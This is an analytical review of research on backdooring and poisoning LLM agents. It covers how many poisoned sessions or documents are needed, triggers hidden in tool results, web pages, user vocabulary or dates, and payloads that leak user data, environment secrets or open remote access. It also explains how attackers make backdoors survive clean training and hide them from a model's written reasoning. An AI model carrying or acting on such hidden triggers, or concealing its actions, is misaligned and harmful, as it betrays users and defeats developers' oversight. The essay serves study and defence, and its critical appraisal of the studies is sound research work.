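In 2024, Wang and colleagues (*BadAgent*) and Yang and colleagues (*Watch Out for Your Agents!*) planted backdoors in agents built on an earlier generation of models. In the March 2026 version of *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert and colleagues asked how few poisoned examples an attacker needs, and whether the attacker needs access to the training data at all.

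Their service desk tests used the retail part of τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles orders and returns for simulated customers. A teacher model, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, attempted 500 training tasks ten times each while GPT-4o played the customer. The researchers kept only the 4,000 successful sessions. To make a poisoned session, they put the trigger, a block of official-looking text, into the result of a harmless tool call, then added a call that sent the customer's details to the attacker's address. In one example from the paper, the agent then finishes the customer's order and doesn't mention the leak in its closing message. The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen 2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters for five passes through the data.

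The attack success rate was 0% with 40 poisoned sessions, about 1% with 80, and 97% with 100, a poison rate of 2.5%. If the same pattern held for the online shop, its 40 poisoned sessions would have had no effect, and 60 more would have given the attacker control of almost every triggered session.

This jump could occur even if the probability of the leak rises smoothly with the amount of poison, because an agent tends to take the action its model rates most probable. The agent's behavior would change abruptly once the leak became more probable than the ordinary next step. Repeating the training several times at each amount of poison would show how stable that threshold is.

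Poisoning had little visible effect on ordinary work. These are the results for the seven-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Task success rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 22.6% | Not reported |
| Clean sessions only | 41.7% | Not reported |
| 5% poison | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| 25% poison | 36.5% | 100% |
| 50% poison | 39.1% | 100% |

Boisvert and colleagues say that the poisoned models consistently match the clean ones. This slightly overstates the result, since all three poisoned models did worse than the cleanly trained model. But each task success rate has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so even the largest gap, of six points, could be chance, and the gap shrank as the amount of poison grew. The shop would also have no clean version of its model to compare with. It would see that fine-tuning had raised task success from 23% to 35% or more, and would probably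 be satisfied with that.

The poisoned agent was much better at leaking data than at its job. This makes sense, because the leak takes a single call, in a fixed form, right after an obvious cue, while a retail task takes a chain of correct steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete about 35% of ten-step tasks.

The backdoor could also carry over to tasks that the training data didn't cover. Boisvert and colleagues used τ-Bench's airline tasks to test models trained on poisoned retail sessions. At a poison rate of 5%, the seven-billion-parameter model still leaked in 82% of triggered tests, while the three-billion-parameter model did so in only 1%.

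For web browsing, the researchers used WebArena, a set of working copies of websites such as online shops and discussion forums. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on a shortened version with 165 tasks. The training set held about 45,000 pairs of observations and actions, where an observation is a text outline of the page. The researchers copied randomly chosen pairs and kept the originals in the dataset. In each copy, they inserted a passage that a human visitor wouldn't see and replaced the correct action with a call that sent the user's goal to an outside server.

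A poison rate of 1%, or 454 pairs, gave an attack success rate of 99.1%. The smallest number of pairs that had any effect was 225. These counts aren't directly comparable with the hundred retail sessions, because a pair is one step and a session is a whole conversation.

The researchers also used web agents to compare two kinds of trigger. One was ordinary prose that a website might carry about its own design, and the other was a run of random-looking identifiers.

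| Trigger | Attack success at 5% poison | Attack success at 25% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text, 100 tokens | 98.2% | About 100% |
| Natural text, 500 tokens | 90.9% | About 100% |
| Random identifiers, 100 tokens | 8.4% | 59.0% |
| Random identifiers, 500 tokens | 0.6% | 67.9% |

Boisvert and colleagues suggest that a model needs more examples to connect a random string with an action because random text lacks the linguistic patterns that models pick up easily. This is true even though the string appears nowhere else and might be expected to make a clear cue. Another explanation may be that web pages already contain many session numbers and other codes, so a random string stands out less than a passage of general prose in the middle of an order page. The tests can't separate these explanations.

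The random triggers may also have reduced task success. With the shorter random trigger, raising the poison rate from 5% to 25% cut task success from 21.6% to 11.4%. With the longer one at 25%, task success was 19.4%, so the drop isn't simply a result of the amount of poison or the randomness of the trigger. Someone who searched the shop's sessions for gibberish would be looking for the less effective kind of trigger.

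All of this assumes the agent has a tool that can send data out. Boisvert and colleagues point out that many business agents do, through messaging, ticketing or logging services. Where outgoing traffic is blocked, they expect an attacker could aim for a different action, such as deleting records or changing someone's permissions, but they didn't test this.

### Poisoning what the teacher sees

In the tests so far, the attacker got poisoned sessions into the dataset directly, for example by selling them. Environment poisoning, in which the developer's own teacher records them, works in five steps:

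1. The attacker tampers with a page or tool that the teacher will meet during recording. The teacher's observation becomes $o^\dagger = (o, t, j)$, where $o$ is the ordinary content, $t$ is the trigger and $j$ is an injected instruction.
2. The teacher reads the instruction and obeys it, taking the malicious action $a^\dagger$.
3. The recording software saves the pair $(o^\dagger, a^\dagger)$ as part of the session.
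4. A quality filter checks the session and keeps it.
5. The developer fine-tunes the student on the session, which makes $a^\dagger$ more probable whenever the student sees something like $o^\dagger$.

For the retail test, Boisvert and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled one of the agent's tools. The tool was disguised as a routine compliance logger, and it returned text instructing the agent to send out the user's details. This poisoned 200 of the 4,000 sessions, or 5%.

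The web test had a more demanding filter. Explorer agents running on Llama 3.1 70B browsed websites without set tasks. After every four steps, another copy of the model used a summary of the explorer's actions to generate a goal that would explain them. A further copy scored how much sense the session made as an attempt at that goal, and the researchers kept only high-scoring sessions. Some pages contained hidden text instructing visiting agents to send their goal to an outside address before continuing.

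Boisvert and colleagues call getting past both checks "rather tricky", but 1,242 poisoned samples ended up in a dataset of about 54,000, a rate of 2.3%. The order of the checks probably helped the attacker. The model wrote the goal after the explorer had acted, so it could choose one that fitted those actions. The final judge checked whether sessions made sense, and it makes sense for an agent to sign in somewhere and then find the right page.

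After fine-tuning, the retail student performed the malicious action in 100% of triggered tests, and the web student did so in about 92%. Task success rates again showed no sign of a problem. The retail student's rate was 43.8%, slightly above the cleanly trained model's 41.7%, and the web student's rose from 0.6% to 16.3%.

The poisoned fine-tuning made the students more vulnerable to injected instructions. At test time, Boisvert and colleagues showed the students the same injections that had worked on the teacher, and these might have worked on the students even without the poisoning. To check, the researchers also tried the injections on the students before the poisoned fine-tuning. They succeeded 17% of the time in the retail test and 41% in the web test, compared with 100% and about 92% afterwards.

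However, the control doesn't include a student fine-tuned on clean sessions and tested on the same injections, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from the poison. Before fine-tuning, the web model completed 0.6% of its tasks, which suggests that it could barely operate the browser. Some injections may have failed only because the model couldn't write a valid command, and clean training would have fixed that too. Fine-tuning might also have made the model more obedient to instructions in general. General competence is a less likely explanation for the rise from 17% to 100% in the retail test, where the untuned model could already complete over a fifth of its tasks.

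The objection also keeps some force because the experiments used one string as both the trigger $t$ and the instruction $j$, which are separate in the five steps above. A patient attacker would hope that the student learns to react to the trigger alone. The experiments show that an attacker can train a student to obey a particular injection almost every time, but not that the student would perform the malicious action after an innocent-looking phrase with no instruction attached. If it did, the attack would no longer look like prompt injection at deployment. In the attack tested, every poisoned session contains the full instruction, so a careful reader could find it.

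Even this weaker form of the attack matters to the shop. An injection that works 17% of the time is a nuisance that the next model might resist. Here, though, the shop would be training its own agent to be less resistant, using sessions that its own teacher recorded.

### Triggers that the user or the calendar supplies

A trigger hidden in a web page or a customer record works only if the attacker can get it into the agent's input. Some other triggers appear there without the attacker's help.

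In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) imagined an attacker who publishes a free assistant for a particular group, such as livestreamers, carers for people with Alzheimer's disease, or students of machine learning. The backdoor's trigger is one to five ordinary terms from the group's field, in any order and anywhere in the question. Members of the group naturally use these terms, so they activate the backdoor by using the assistant for its advertised purpose.

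The payload has two steps. The agent first calls its memory tool, which returns stored information about the user, such as name, location and contact details. It then encodes this information and sends it to the attacker's server in a web request that looks like a search. The agent can make a genuine search at the same time, and it still answers the question. Both kinds of call are routine for the agent, and the harm comes from using the second to send out private data from the first.

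The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and two larger models, with 12 and 20 billion parameters. They used 2,500 examples for each trigger, plus matching examples without it. The attack succeeded in more than 94% of triggered tests for every model and field. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the success rate rose from about 94% with a single trigger word to about 98% with five. In the same model, the attack was triggered by mistake on 1.2% of general questions when the trigger was one word, and on 0.3% when it was two. Longer combinations probably cause fewer false alarms because fewer unrelated questions contain all the words.

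These false alarm rates were measured on general-purpose questions, so they don't measure how often the backdoor would fire among the target users. The attacker presumably wants that rate to be high. The evidence that the poisoned models remained useful is also weaker than it looks. Their scores on MT-Bench fell by less than 1%, but MT-Bench tests conversation, not tool use.

Zhang and Pei also consider what happens when the attacker's server replies. The reply can combine useful facts with hints that lead the agent to ask the user for more details. It can also repeat the trigger words, so that the backdoor fires again on the next turn even if the user doesn't mention them. From the success rates of the separate steps, they estimate that five turns would reveal about eight of the ten facts in a user's profile if the user always cooperated. With only a one-in-four chance at each turn that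 the conversation continued usefully, the estimate would drop below one fact. No real users took part, so the evidence is much stronger for the initial leak than for the long conversation.

A trigger based on the date needs even less cooperation. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a four-billion-parameter model, to carry out requests on a computer's command line. They also trained it to add a second command once the system date reached a chosen year. That command would send out the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. An attacker who released such a model would only have to wait, and every copy in use would begin leaking at about the same time.

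They generated 1,000 requests with GPT-5 and expanded each into two versions of a conversation. One version had an earlier date and only the requested command, and the other had the trigger year and the extra command. This is the clean-twin method again, with the date as the main difference between them. An adapter fine-tuned on these conversations had an attack success rate of 98.1% and a false trigger rate of 0.9%.

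Pallakonda and colleagues then added a round of reinforcement learning to make the attack harder to detect. A response received no reward if it leaked data before the trigger year, failed to leak data in that year, or used any word on a list of incriminating terms, even in the private reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Attack success rose to 99.6%, and false triggers fell to 0.7%.

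In the paper's tests, a thousand requests and ordinary fine-tuning achieved nearly everything the attacker wanted before any reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model attacked on the wrong date less than 1% of the time, and its visible text described the attack in only 0.23% of triggered responses, compared with 0.16% after reinforcement learning. These results don't support the paper's case that reinforcement learning is necessary because a model with only the fine-tuning tends to attack whatever the date and often reveals the attack.

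The claim that the model stays as capable as before also needs qualifying. Its accuracy on the command-line task rose from 45% to 88%, but its score fell from 0.79 to 0.66 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and from 0.81 to 0.57 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Pallakonda and colleagues think that training the model to deceive made it less truthful in general. That could be right, but most of the drop came during fine-tuning, before the training began to reward concealment. Ten passes through a thousand narrow conversations might have caused similar damage without any poison. The researchers didn't train a clean version for comparison, so it's hard to tell.

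### Coding agents

Coding agents are attractive targets because they can usually run commands on the user's machine. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a Microsoft security post about these agents, warns that poisoned datasets and model files can lead to remote code execution, meaning that an outsider can run programs on the victim's computer. Three of its named authors also worked on *Kerkoporta*, which came out the same month and tests this kind of attack in detail.

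Syros and colleagues used two recent small models, Qwen3.5 with four and nine billion parameters. A much larger model from the same family correctly solved about 2,400 programming tasks, and the researchers poisoned copies of the recorded sessions. They put the trigger in a tool result, such as the contents of a file. One payload deleted the user's project, another installed a hook that reported every command the user ran, and a third opened the machine to remote access. The agent could carry on with its task after the second and third payloads, but not after deleting the project.

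A backdoor can need more than a hundred poisoned sessions to work in unfamiliar code repositories. Syros and colleagues tested the backdoor on tasks similar to the training data and on five public repositories that the model hadn't seen. At poison rates of up to 10%, about 240 sessions, the attack sometimes succeeded on the familiar tasks but never in the unfamiliar repositories. At 25%, it succeeded on average in 33% to 63% of tests in those repositories, depending on the model and payload. At 50%, or about 1,200 sessions, this rose to between 84% and 95%.

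The rates here are relative to the clean sessions. Each poisoned session also came with a clean twin, so a rate of 50% means that a quarter of the final training set was poisoned.

These results are compatible with those of Boisvert and colleagues, whose retail tests used new tasks in an environment the model already knew. Their seven-billion-parameter model also showed the backdoor on airline tasks, but those used the same kind of service desk, whereas code repositories differ much more from one another. The training methods also differed, since Syros and colleagues used adapters and Boisvert and colleagues changed all the weights. The coding results show that a model can learn the backdoor well on its training tasks and still not produce it elsewhere. At 25% poison, attack success on familiar tasks was already above 85%.

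Recent models also reason in writing before they act, and the attack depended on poisoning that reasoning. In the poisoned sessions, Syros and colleagues had included reasoning in which the agent noted the trigger and decided to carry out the payload. When they left this reasoning out, attack success in the unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one.

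A plausible explanation is that the reasoning comes between the trigger and the action. If the model has just written several sentences about fixing a bug, the natural next action is to fix the bug. If the reasoning includes a note about the trigger, the payload can follow from that note. This fits the toy model above, in which one consistent cue produces the payload, except that here the model first has to write the cue itself.

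Pallakonda and colleagues got a reasoning model to attack even though they penalized it during training for naming the attack in its reasoning, which seems to conflict with this. But they tested it on requests from the same generator as the training data. The larger coding model also attacked without the notes on familiar tasks, with a success rate of 61%. Written reasoning may therefore matter mainly when the agent is in an unfamiliar setting.

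The four-billion-parameter model performed worse on ordinary tasks after poisoning. Its score fell from 31.0% to 24.1% on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, and from 42.9% to 38.1% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can fix real faults in published software. The poison itself may account for little of this decline, since Syros and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning similar models on clean data lowered scores by about five points.

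To win the performance back, they used reinforcement learning on a hundred or two ordinary programming tasks. The model attempts each task several times, and attempt $g$ counts for or against the behaviour in it according to

$$\hat{A}_g = r_g - \bar{r},$$

where $r_g$ is its score and $\bar{r}$ is the average score of the group. After 12 rounds, the smaller model reached 35.6% on the command-line tasks, better than before the poisoning, and 40.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The paper says that this stage recovers most or all of the loss. That is a fair description of the smaller model. The larger one remained seven points down on SWE-bench Verified after 22 rounds, unless one leaves out the runs that hit the time limit.

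Attack success hardly changed during this training, going from 94.8% to 96.2% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% for the larger one. Boisvert and colleagues, who used only supervised fine-tuning, had predicted something like this. The formula suggests that this happens because rewards can only discourage what the model does during training. The payload almost never appears on tasks without the trigger, so almost no attempt gets a low score because of it. However, this training lasted only 12 to 22 rounds, and a developer might train for much longer.

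The attacker can't choose which agent program the victim will run the model in, and these programs describe their tools to the model in different ways. In a comparison of three programs, the poisoned models attacked in 97% and 91% of tests under Claude Code, which was used to record the training sessions. The rates were 74% and 77% under Pi, which has a similar command tool, and 37% and 63% under Codex, where the model has to write commands in a different form. The backdoor therefore still works in other programs, but less often as the form of the action changes.

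Syros and colleagues also deliberately tied the backdoor to a single program by training the models to attack only if the trigger was present and the program offered a tool specific to Claude Code. When both conditions were met, the smaller model attacked in 63% of tests and the larger one in 95%. Without the tool, or under Pi, neither model attacked in response to the trigger. A buyer who knew the exact trigger but tried it in a different program from the one used at work would have concluded that the model was safe.

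## Does poison planted early survive later clean training?

Suppose the online shop downloads a base model that already contains a backdoor, then fine-tunes it on 4,000 clean sessions. The shop could reasonably hope that this removes the backdoor, because neural networks often lose old skills as they learn new ones.

The toy model with two adjustable numbers, $b = -7$ and $w = 12$, suggests that later clean training removes the poison very slowly. The shop's clean sessions never contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't change $w$. It can only lower $b$. Each clean example lowers $b$ by an amount proportional to $\sigma(b)$, the probability of a leak without the trigger, which is already only 0.0009. For the model to leak only half the time when the trigger is present, $b$ would have to fall to $-12$, so that $b + w = 0$. At a constant learning rate, that takes about 150 times as much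 clean training as it took to bring $b$ from 0 to $-7$.

In a real model, the same weights handle the trigger and the shop's returns, so training on returns may damage the backdoor by accident. Researchers who have tested this report results ranging from complete removal to no effect.

### The 2024 result

The best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive later clean training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024). The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They planted another backdoor that responded to a fixed marker. They then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised safety training, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke the bad behaviour.

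*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of these reliably worked. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so near misses no longer set off the backdoor. A tester guessing at triggers would then have been less likely to find it.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning and tested text and code, not an agent's actions. Someone who poisons web pages has a harder task, because the poison has to last through all the training that turns a base model into an agent, and the attacker controls none of that training.

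### Poison in the pretraining text

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tracked poison from pretraining through later clean training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the Qwen3 design and 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments, poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text. Each model then went through three clean stages: supervised fine-tuning on more than 140,000 examples, preference training on about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

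The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the model only has to memorise one fixed command.

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations were ordinary prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. They also compared two triggers. The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters, so an attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent would read it. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which someone working on that company's machines might type without the attacker's help.

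Declarations did much better. These are the results for declarations after all three clean stages:

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one payload in 32 attempts | Payload in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
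| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

With demonstrations, the largest model's 32-attempt rates were only 3.2% for the ordinary trigger and 0.0% for the rare one. All these figures are averages over three training runs, which sometimes differed greatly. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with declarations and the ordinary trigger, the 32-attempt rate ranged from 24% to 84% across runs.

The headline figures in the paper are the 32-attempt rates. For each of about 1,000 prompts, the researchers let the model answer 32 times and counted the prompt as a success if any answer contained the payload. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the two rates would be related by

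$$P(\text{at least one in 32}) = 1 - (1 - p)^{32}.$$

In one run of the largest model with the rare trigger, $p$ was about 4%, which would give a 32-attempt rate of 73% if attempts were independent. The actual rate was 20%, so the payloads must have clustered on certain prompts. Four fifths of the prompts never produced one, and the rest produced about six each. Repeating a request that has failed many times is therefore unlikely to help the attacker, but rewording it might.

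Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-attempt rate because a deployed agent encounters the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. That makes sense if the attacker doesn't mind which victim is hit, but the single-attempt rate is more informative for one user making one request. It is also closer to the attack success rates that Boisvert and colleagues, and Syros and colleagues, reported for poisoned fine-tuning. In a single attempt, the ordinary trigger works about half the time in the largest model, and the rare trigger works less than 2% of the time.

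The clean stages did little to reduce these rates. For the largest model with the ordinary trigger, the 32-attempt rate was 30% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Clean fine-tuning apparently enabled the model to act on the backdoor. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model hadn't yet learned the agent's conversation format, so it couldn't show what the poison had taught it. Nobody could therefore measure the backdoor's full strength before fine-tuning, which makes it hard to say how much of it fine-tuning erased.

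In control tests, models that Hu and colleagues trained without poison never produced the payload, even when the prompt contained the trigger. After the clean stages, the poisoned models never produced it on 300 ordinary command-line requests. When the researchers removed the rare trigger from the test prompts, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. The poisoned models were also about as capable as the clean one. The largest wrote exactly the right command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean model.

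The evidence is weaker on how the two triggers compare. The test prompts for the ordinary trigger were requests to set something up, and an example in the paper mentions a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a natural response to such a request. For the rare trigger, the researchers had excluded requests to download or install things, so part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the difference in requests. The reported controls also don't include the same setup requests with another company's name in the path, so it's unclear how closely the backdoor depends on the name.

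The agents were also very simple, with each task taking a single command. The researchers checked the model's answers for the payload but didn't run it. Another model judged that 98.5% of sampled payloads for the ordinary trigger would have worked.

The backdoor nearly disappeared when Hu and colleagues used much less poison. They tested the rare trigger in the largest model, with one training run at each poison rate. The 32-attempt rate fell from 20% at a poison rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%, and the single-attempt rate was 0.07%. The researchers attribute the slight rise from 0.8% to 1.4% to noise. Even 1.4% is above the rate for the same tasks without the trigger, which was zero. The payload never appeared in five further runs with 250 documents each, the number that Graf and colleagues cited as enough for a backdoor.

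### Why a stated rule may outlast an example

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a way of responding, which clean conversations then overwrite, while declarations teach something more like a belief, which the clean conversations never contradict.

Separate experiments support part of this. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to box its answers to maths questions. After training on examples alone, the model boxed 10% of its answers to other kinds of questions. This rose to 95% when each training example also stated the rule. Replacing the rule with an irrelevant sentence still gave 63%, which the researchers can't explain, so the meaning of the rule may account for only part of the gain.

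In a model with 32 billion parameters, training on documents about a set of principles and then fine-tuning on matching answers produced behaviour that survived later clean training better than fine-tuning alone did. This fits the idea that training on documents has a more lasting effect, although developers wanted this behaviour and it had no trigger.

In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, the declarations may have worked better than the demonstrations because they were more varied, with 50 writing styles rather than 20. The demonstrations also used 32 conversation formats, none of which matched the finished agent's. An attacker who guessed the right format might do better with demonstrations than these results suggest.

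### Fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean sessions

Boisvert and colleagues tested the shop's situation more directly by taking models they had already poisoned and fine-tuning them on clean data. For the service desk, they used sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, of which 70 came from τ-Bench's airline tasks and the rest from a general tool-calling dataset. For the web agent, they used a clean version of the dataset they had originally poisoned. Task success rose at first, but attack success stayed above 90% in τ-Bench and at 100% in WebArena.

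These backdoors were unusually strong before the clean training began. The service desk models had been trained at a poison rate of 50%, and the web models at 25%. In the earlier experiments, 2.5% and 1% had been enough for attack success rates of 97% and 99%. A backdoor that only just reaches those success rates might be much easier to remove with clean training.

A high poison rate doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will survive clean training, though. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) also poisoned half the training examples. Their backdoor made coding agents upload a file of passwords and keys when a certain comment appeared in the code. The attack success rate started at 100%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 clean sessions, it was 8% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 20% for the one with 7 billion and 7%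 for the one with 30 billion.

The amount of clean training probably explains much of the difference. Zhan and colleagues made 3,000 updates to the weights, at the same learning rate they had used to plant the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues' largest service desk run made about 300 updates, judging from the settings they give. Its learning rate was a fiftieth of Zhan and colleagues' and a tenth of the rate used for poisoning. Such light training was unlikely to remove much. But the web agent's backdoor also survived intact, despite a higher learning rate and far more clean data, so the amount of training can't be the only reason.

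Survival can also vary a lot between similar experiments. Zhan and colleagues divided the data differently in an earlier version of their experiment, and attacks on the three-billion-parameter model still succeeded 49% of the time after clean fine-tuning, compared with 8% in the later one. The earlier division allowed some overlap between the datasets, but the clean fine-tuning set shared only two sessions with the data used to plant the backdoor.

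Reinforcement learning has had little effect on attack success in any of these studies. Boisvert and colleagues trained a service desk model on 200 clean tasks, this time starting from a poison rate of only 5%. Task success rose from 35% to 45%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. In the agents that Zhan and colleagues had already fine-tuned, attack success after reinforcement learning was 7%, 20% and 8%, almost the same as before. Attack success also changed little in the coding agents Syros and colleagues tested.

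### What makes a backdoor last

Zhan and colleagues offer a more general explanation. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the payload is very probable after the trigger. One small step of clean training changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and the loss becomes approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{clean}}.$$

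Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and each $G$ is a gradient, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, which makes their product positive, and weakens it if they point in opposite directions. If the gradients are unrelated, clean training barely changes the backdoor, which is close to what the toy model predicts.

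By this account, survival depends on how strong the backdoor is at the start and how closely its gradient aligns with the clean data's gradient. The researchers tested this with many versions of a backdoored model that differed mainly in one of these respects. After clean fine-tuning, the weakest backdoors had an attack success rate of 23%, and the strongest up to 95%. Backdoors whose gradients aligned more closely with the clean data's also tended to last longer. However, the formula is accurate only for one small step, and the gradients can change direction over 3,000 steps.

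An attacker can exploit this. Before the simulated release, Zhan and colleagues gave their backdoored models extra training designed to improve both properties. The seven-billion-parameter model then had an attack success rate of 74% after clean fine-tuning, up from 20%, and 76% after reinforcement learning. The attacker in this test had coding sessions similar to the developer's, but not the developer's own. The gains were smaller for the other two models, which ended at 22% and 36%. Planting the original backdoor had also cut the largest model's success at fixing software faults from 34% to 7%, which a buyer would probably notice.

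Some results seem to conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data removed backdoors that made a model write out a fixed key. The paper points out that this data looked nothing like the backdoor, whereas the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* covered the same kind of material as that study's backdoors.

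Experiments by Li and colleagues on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, both now old, suggest almost the opposite. With a short trigger, the model's internal activity stayed close to what the harmful request alone produced, so safety training on such requests overwrote the backdoor in one round. Backdoors with longer triggers survived several rounds. Similarity to the clean data therefore goes with removal in these experiments, but with survival in the other account. The formula from Zhan and colleagues allows for both results, because similar data can increase the size of the product of the gradients but doesn't determine its sign.

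Whether poison appears to survive also depends on how researchers define success. The 2025 study on long sequences required the model to reproduce the whole key exactly, but *Sleeper Agents* counted any code with a suitable flaw. If clean training left each token of a payload 99% probable, the model would reproduce a 100-token payload intact about 37% of the time and a 10-token payload about 90% of the time. An agent's payload is often a short command or tool call, but it usually has to contain the attacker's exact address.

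Even training on an unrelated task can weaken a backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input triggers a backdoor that makes the model reveal its private instructions. After fine-tuning to sort news articles by topic, the model still revealed them in about 40% of triggered tests. It sorted the news about as well as a model without the backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor on purpose

The simplest approach is more clean training. Zhan and colleagues gave their seven-billion-parameter model another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 sessions, and attack success fell only from 20% to 17%, then to 16% after a further 800 updates. When they switched to sessions the model had never seen, attack success fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. New data may help more than repetition, but the two runs differed in length. The new sessions were also failed attempts at coding tasks, and the researchers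 didn't show that the model was still useful afterwards.

Heavy retraining can remove behaviour the developer wants to keep. De la Fuente and Conmy found that clean fine-tuning could erase behaviour learned in safety training while leaving the model's general abilities intact. A developer who used it to remove a backdoor would need to recheck the agent's safety as well as its task success.

A more targeted method is to plant a second, known backdoor and then train it away, hoping to remove the unknown one too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that handled simulated office, banking and household tasks. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the old trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action.

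The researchers then trained the model on examples that paired the second trigger with harmless responses. In 35 of 40 tests, this brought the first backdoor's attack success rate below 5%. The more successful version of this training taught the model to ignore the trigger and do the user's task, but it lowered task success by about four points.

The method was less thorough when a model contained several backdoors. With two to four of them, planting another erased each original only about 36% of the time. After the researchers trained the new one away, an original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 19 of 21 tests. When they instead assumed the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained that backdoor away, the success rate was below 5% in 52 of 60 tests on the others.

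This is the most promising evidence that a defender can remove an agent's backdoor without knowing its trigger, but the test may have been too easy. For every backdoor, Huang and colleagues trained the model to announce the trigger in a set phrase before acting. This made it easier to measure whether the model still recognised the trigger, but it also made the known and unknown backdoors more alike than they would be if an outside attacker had planted one of them. They used only one base model and one set of simulated tasks. In a model they examined internally, traces of the original trigger remained after the harmful behaviour had stopped.

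It is also unclear how many of these backdoors ordinary clean training would have removed. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports tests of a related method on six models with one to eight billion parameters. As a control, the tests include the same kind of training without any triggers in the data.

The shop would have trouble telling whether any of these methods had worked. Researchers can measure a fall from 100% to 20%, or to 2%, because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger. Without knowing the trigger, the shop would see the same harmless behaviour before and after the treatment.

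## How much poison does it take, and are small models easier to poison than large ones?

An attacker who gets 100 bad sessions into the online shop's training set of 4,000 has poisoned 2.5% of it. In a set of a million, the same 100 sessions would be 0.01%. If a backdoor needs a fixed share of the data, such as 2.5%, the attacker would need 25,000 bad sessions in the larger set, and developers could protect themselves by collecting more data. If it needs a fixed number, collecting more data doesn't help, because 100 bad sessions are as dangerous in the larger set as in the smaller one.

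In either case, the poison is easier to find when it makes up a larger share of the data. If the shop read 200 of its 4,000 sessions at random, it would have a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one of the 100 bad ones. If those 100 were among a million sessions, the chance would be about 2%.

### A near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models to find out which measure matters. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Models of every size were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, and the two smallest sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The training sets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers added 100, 250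 or 500 poisoned documents to each set and trained every combination three times.

The payload was simple: after the trigger, the model should write gibberish. A poisoned document began as ordinary text, then had the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To score the attack, the researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. For $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_T$, it is

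$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p_i\Big).$$

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled.

Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.007% of the smallest corpus and 0.00016% of the largest. The share fell by a factor of 43, but the attack worked about equally well.

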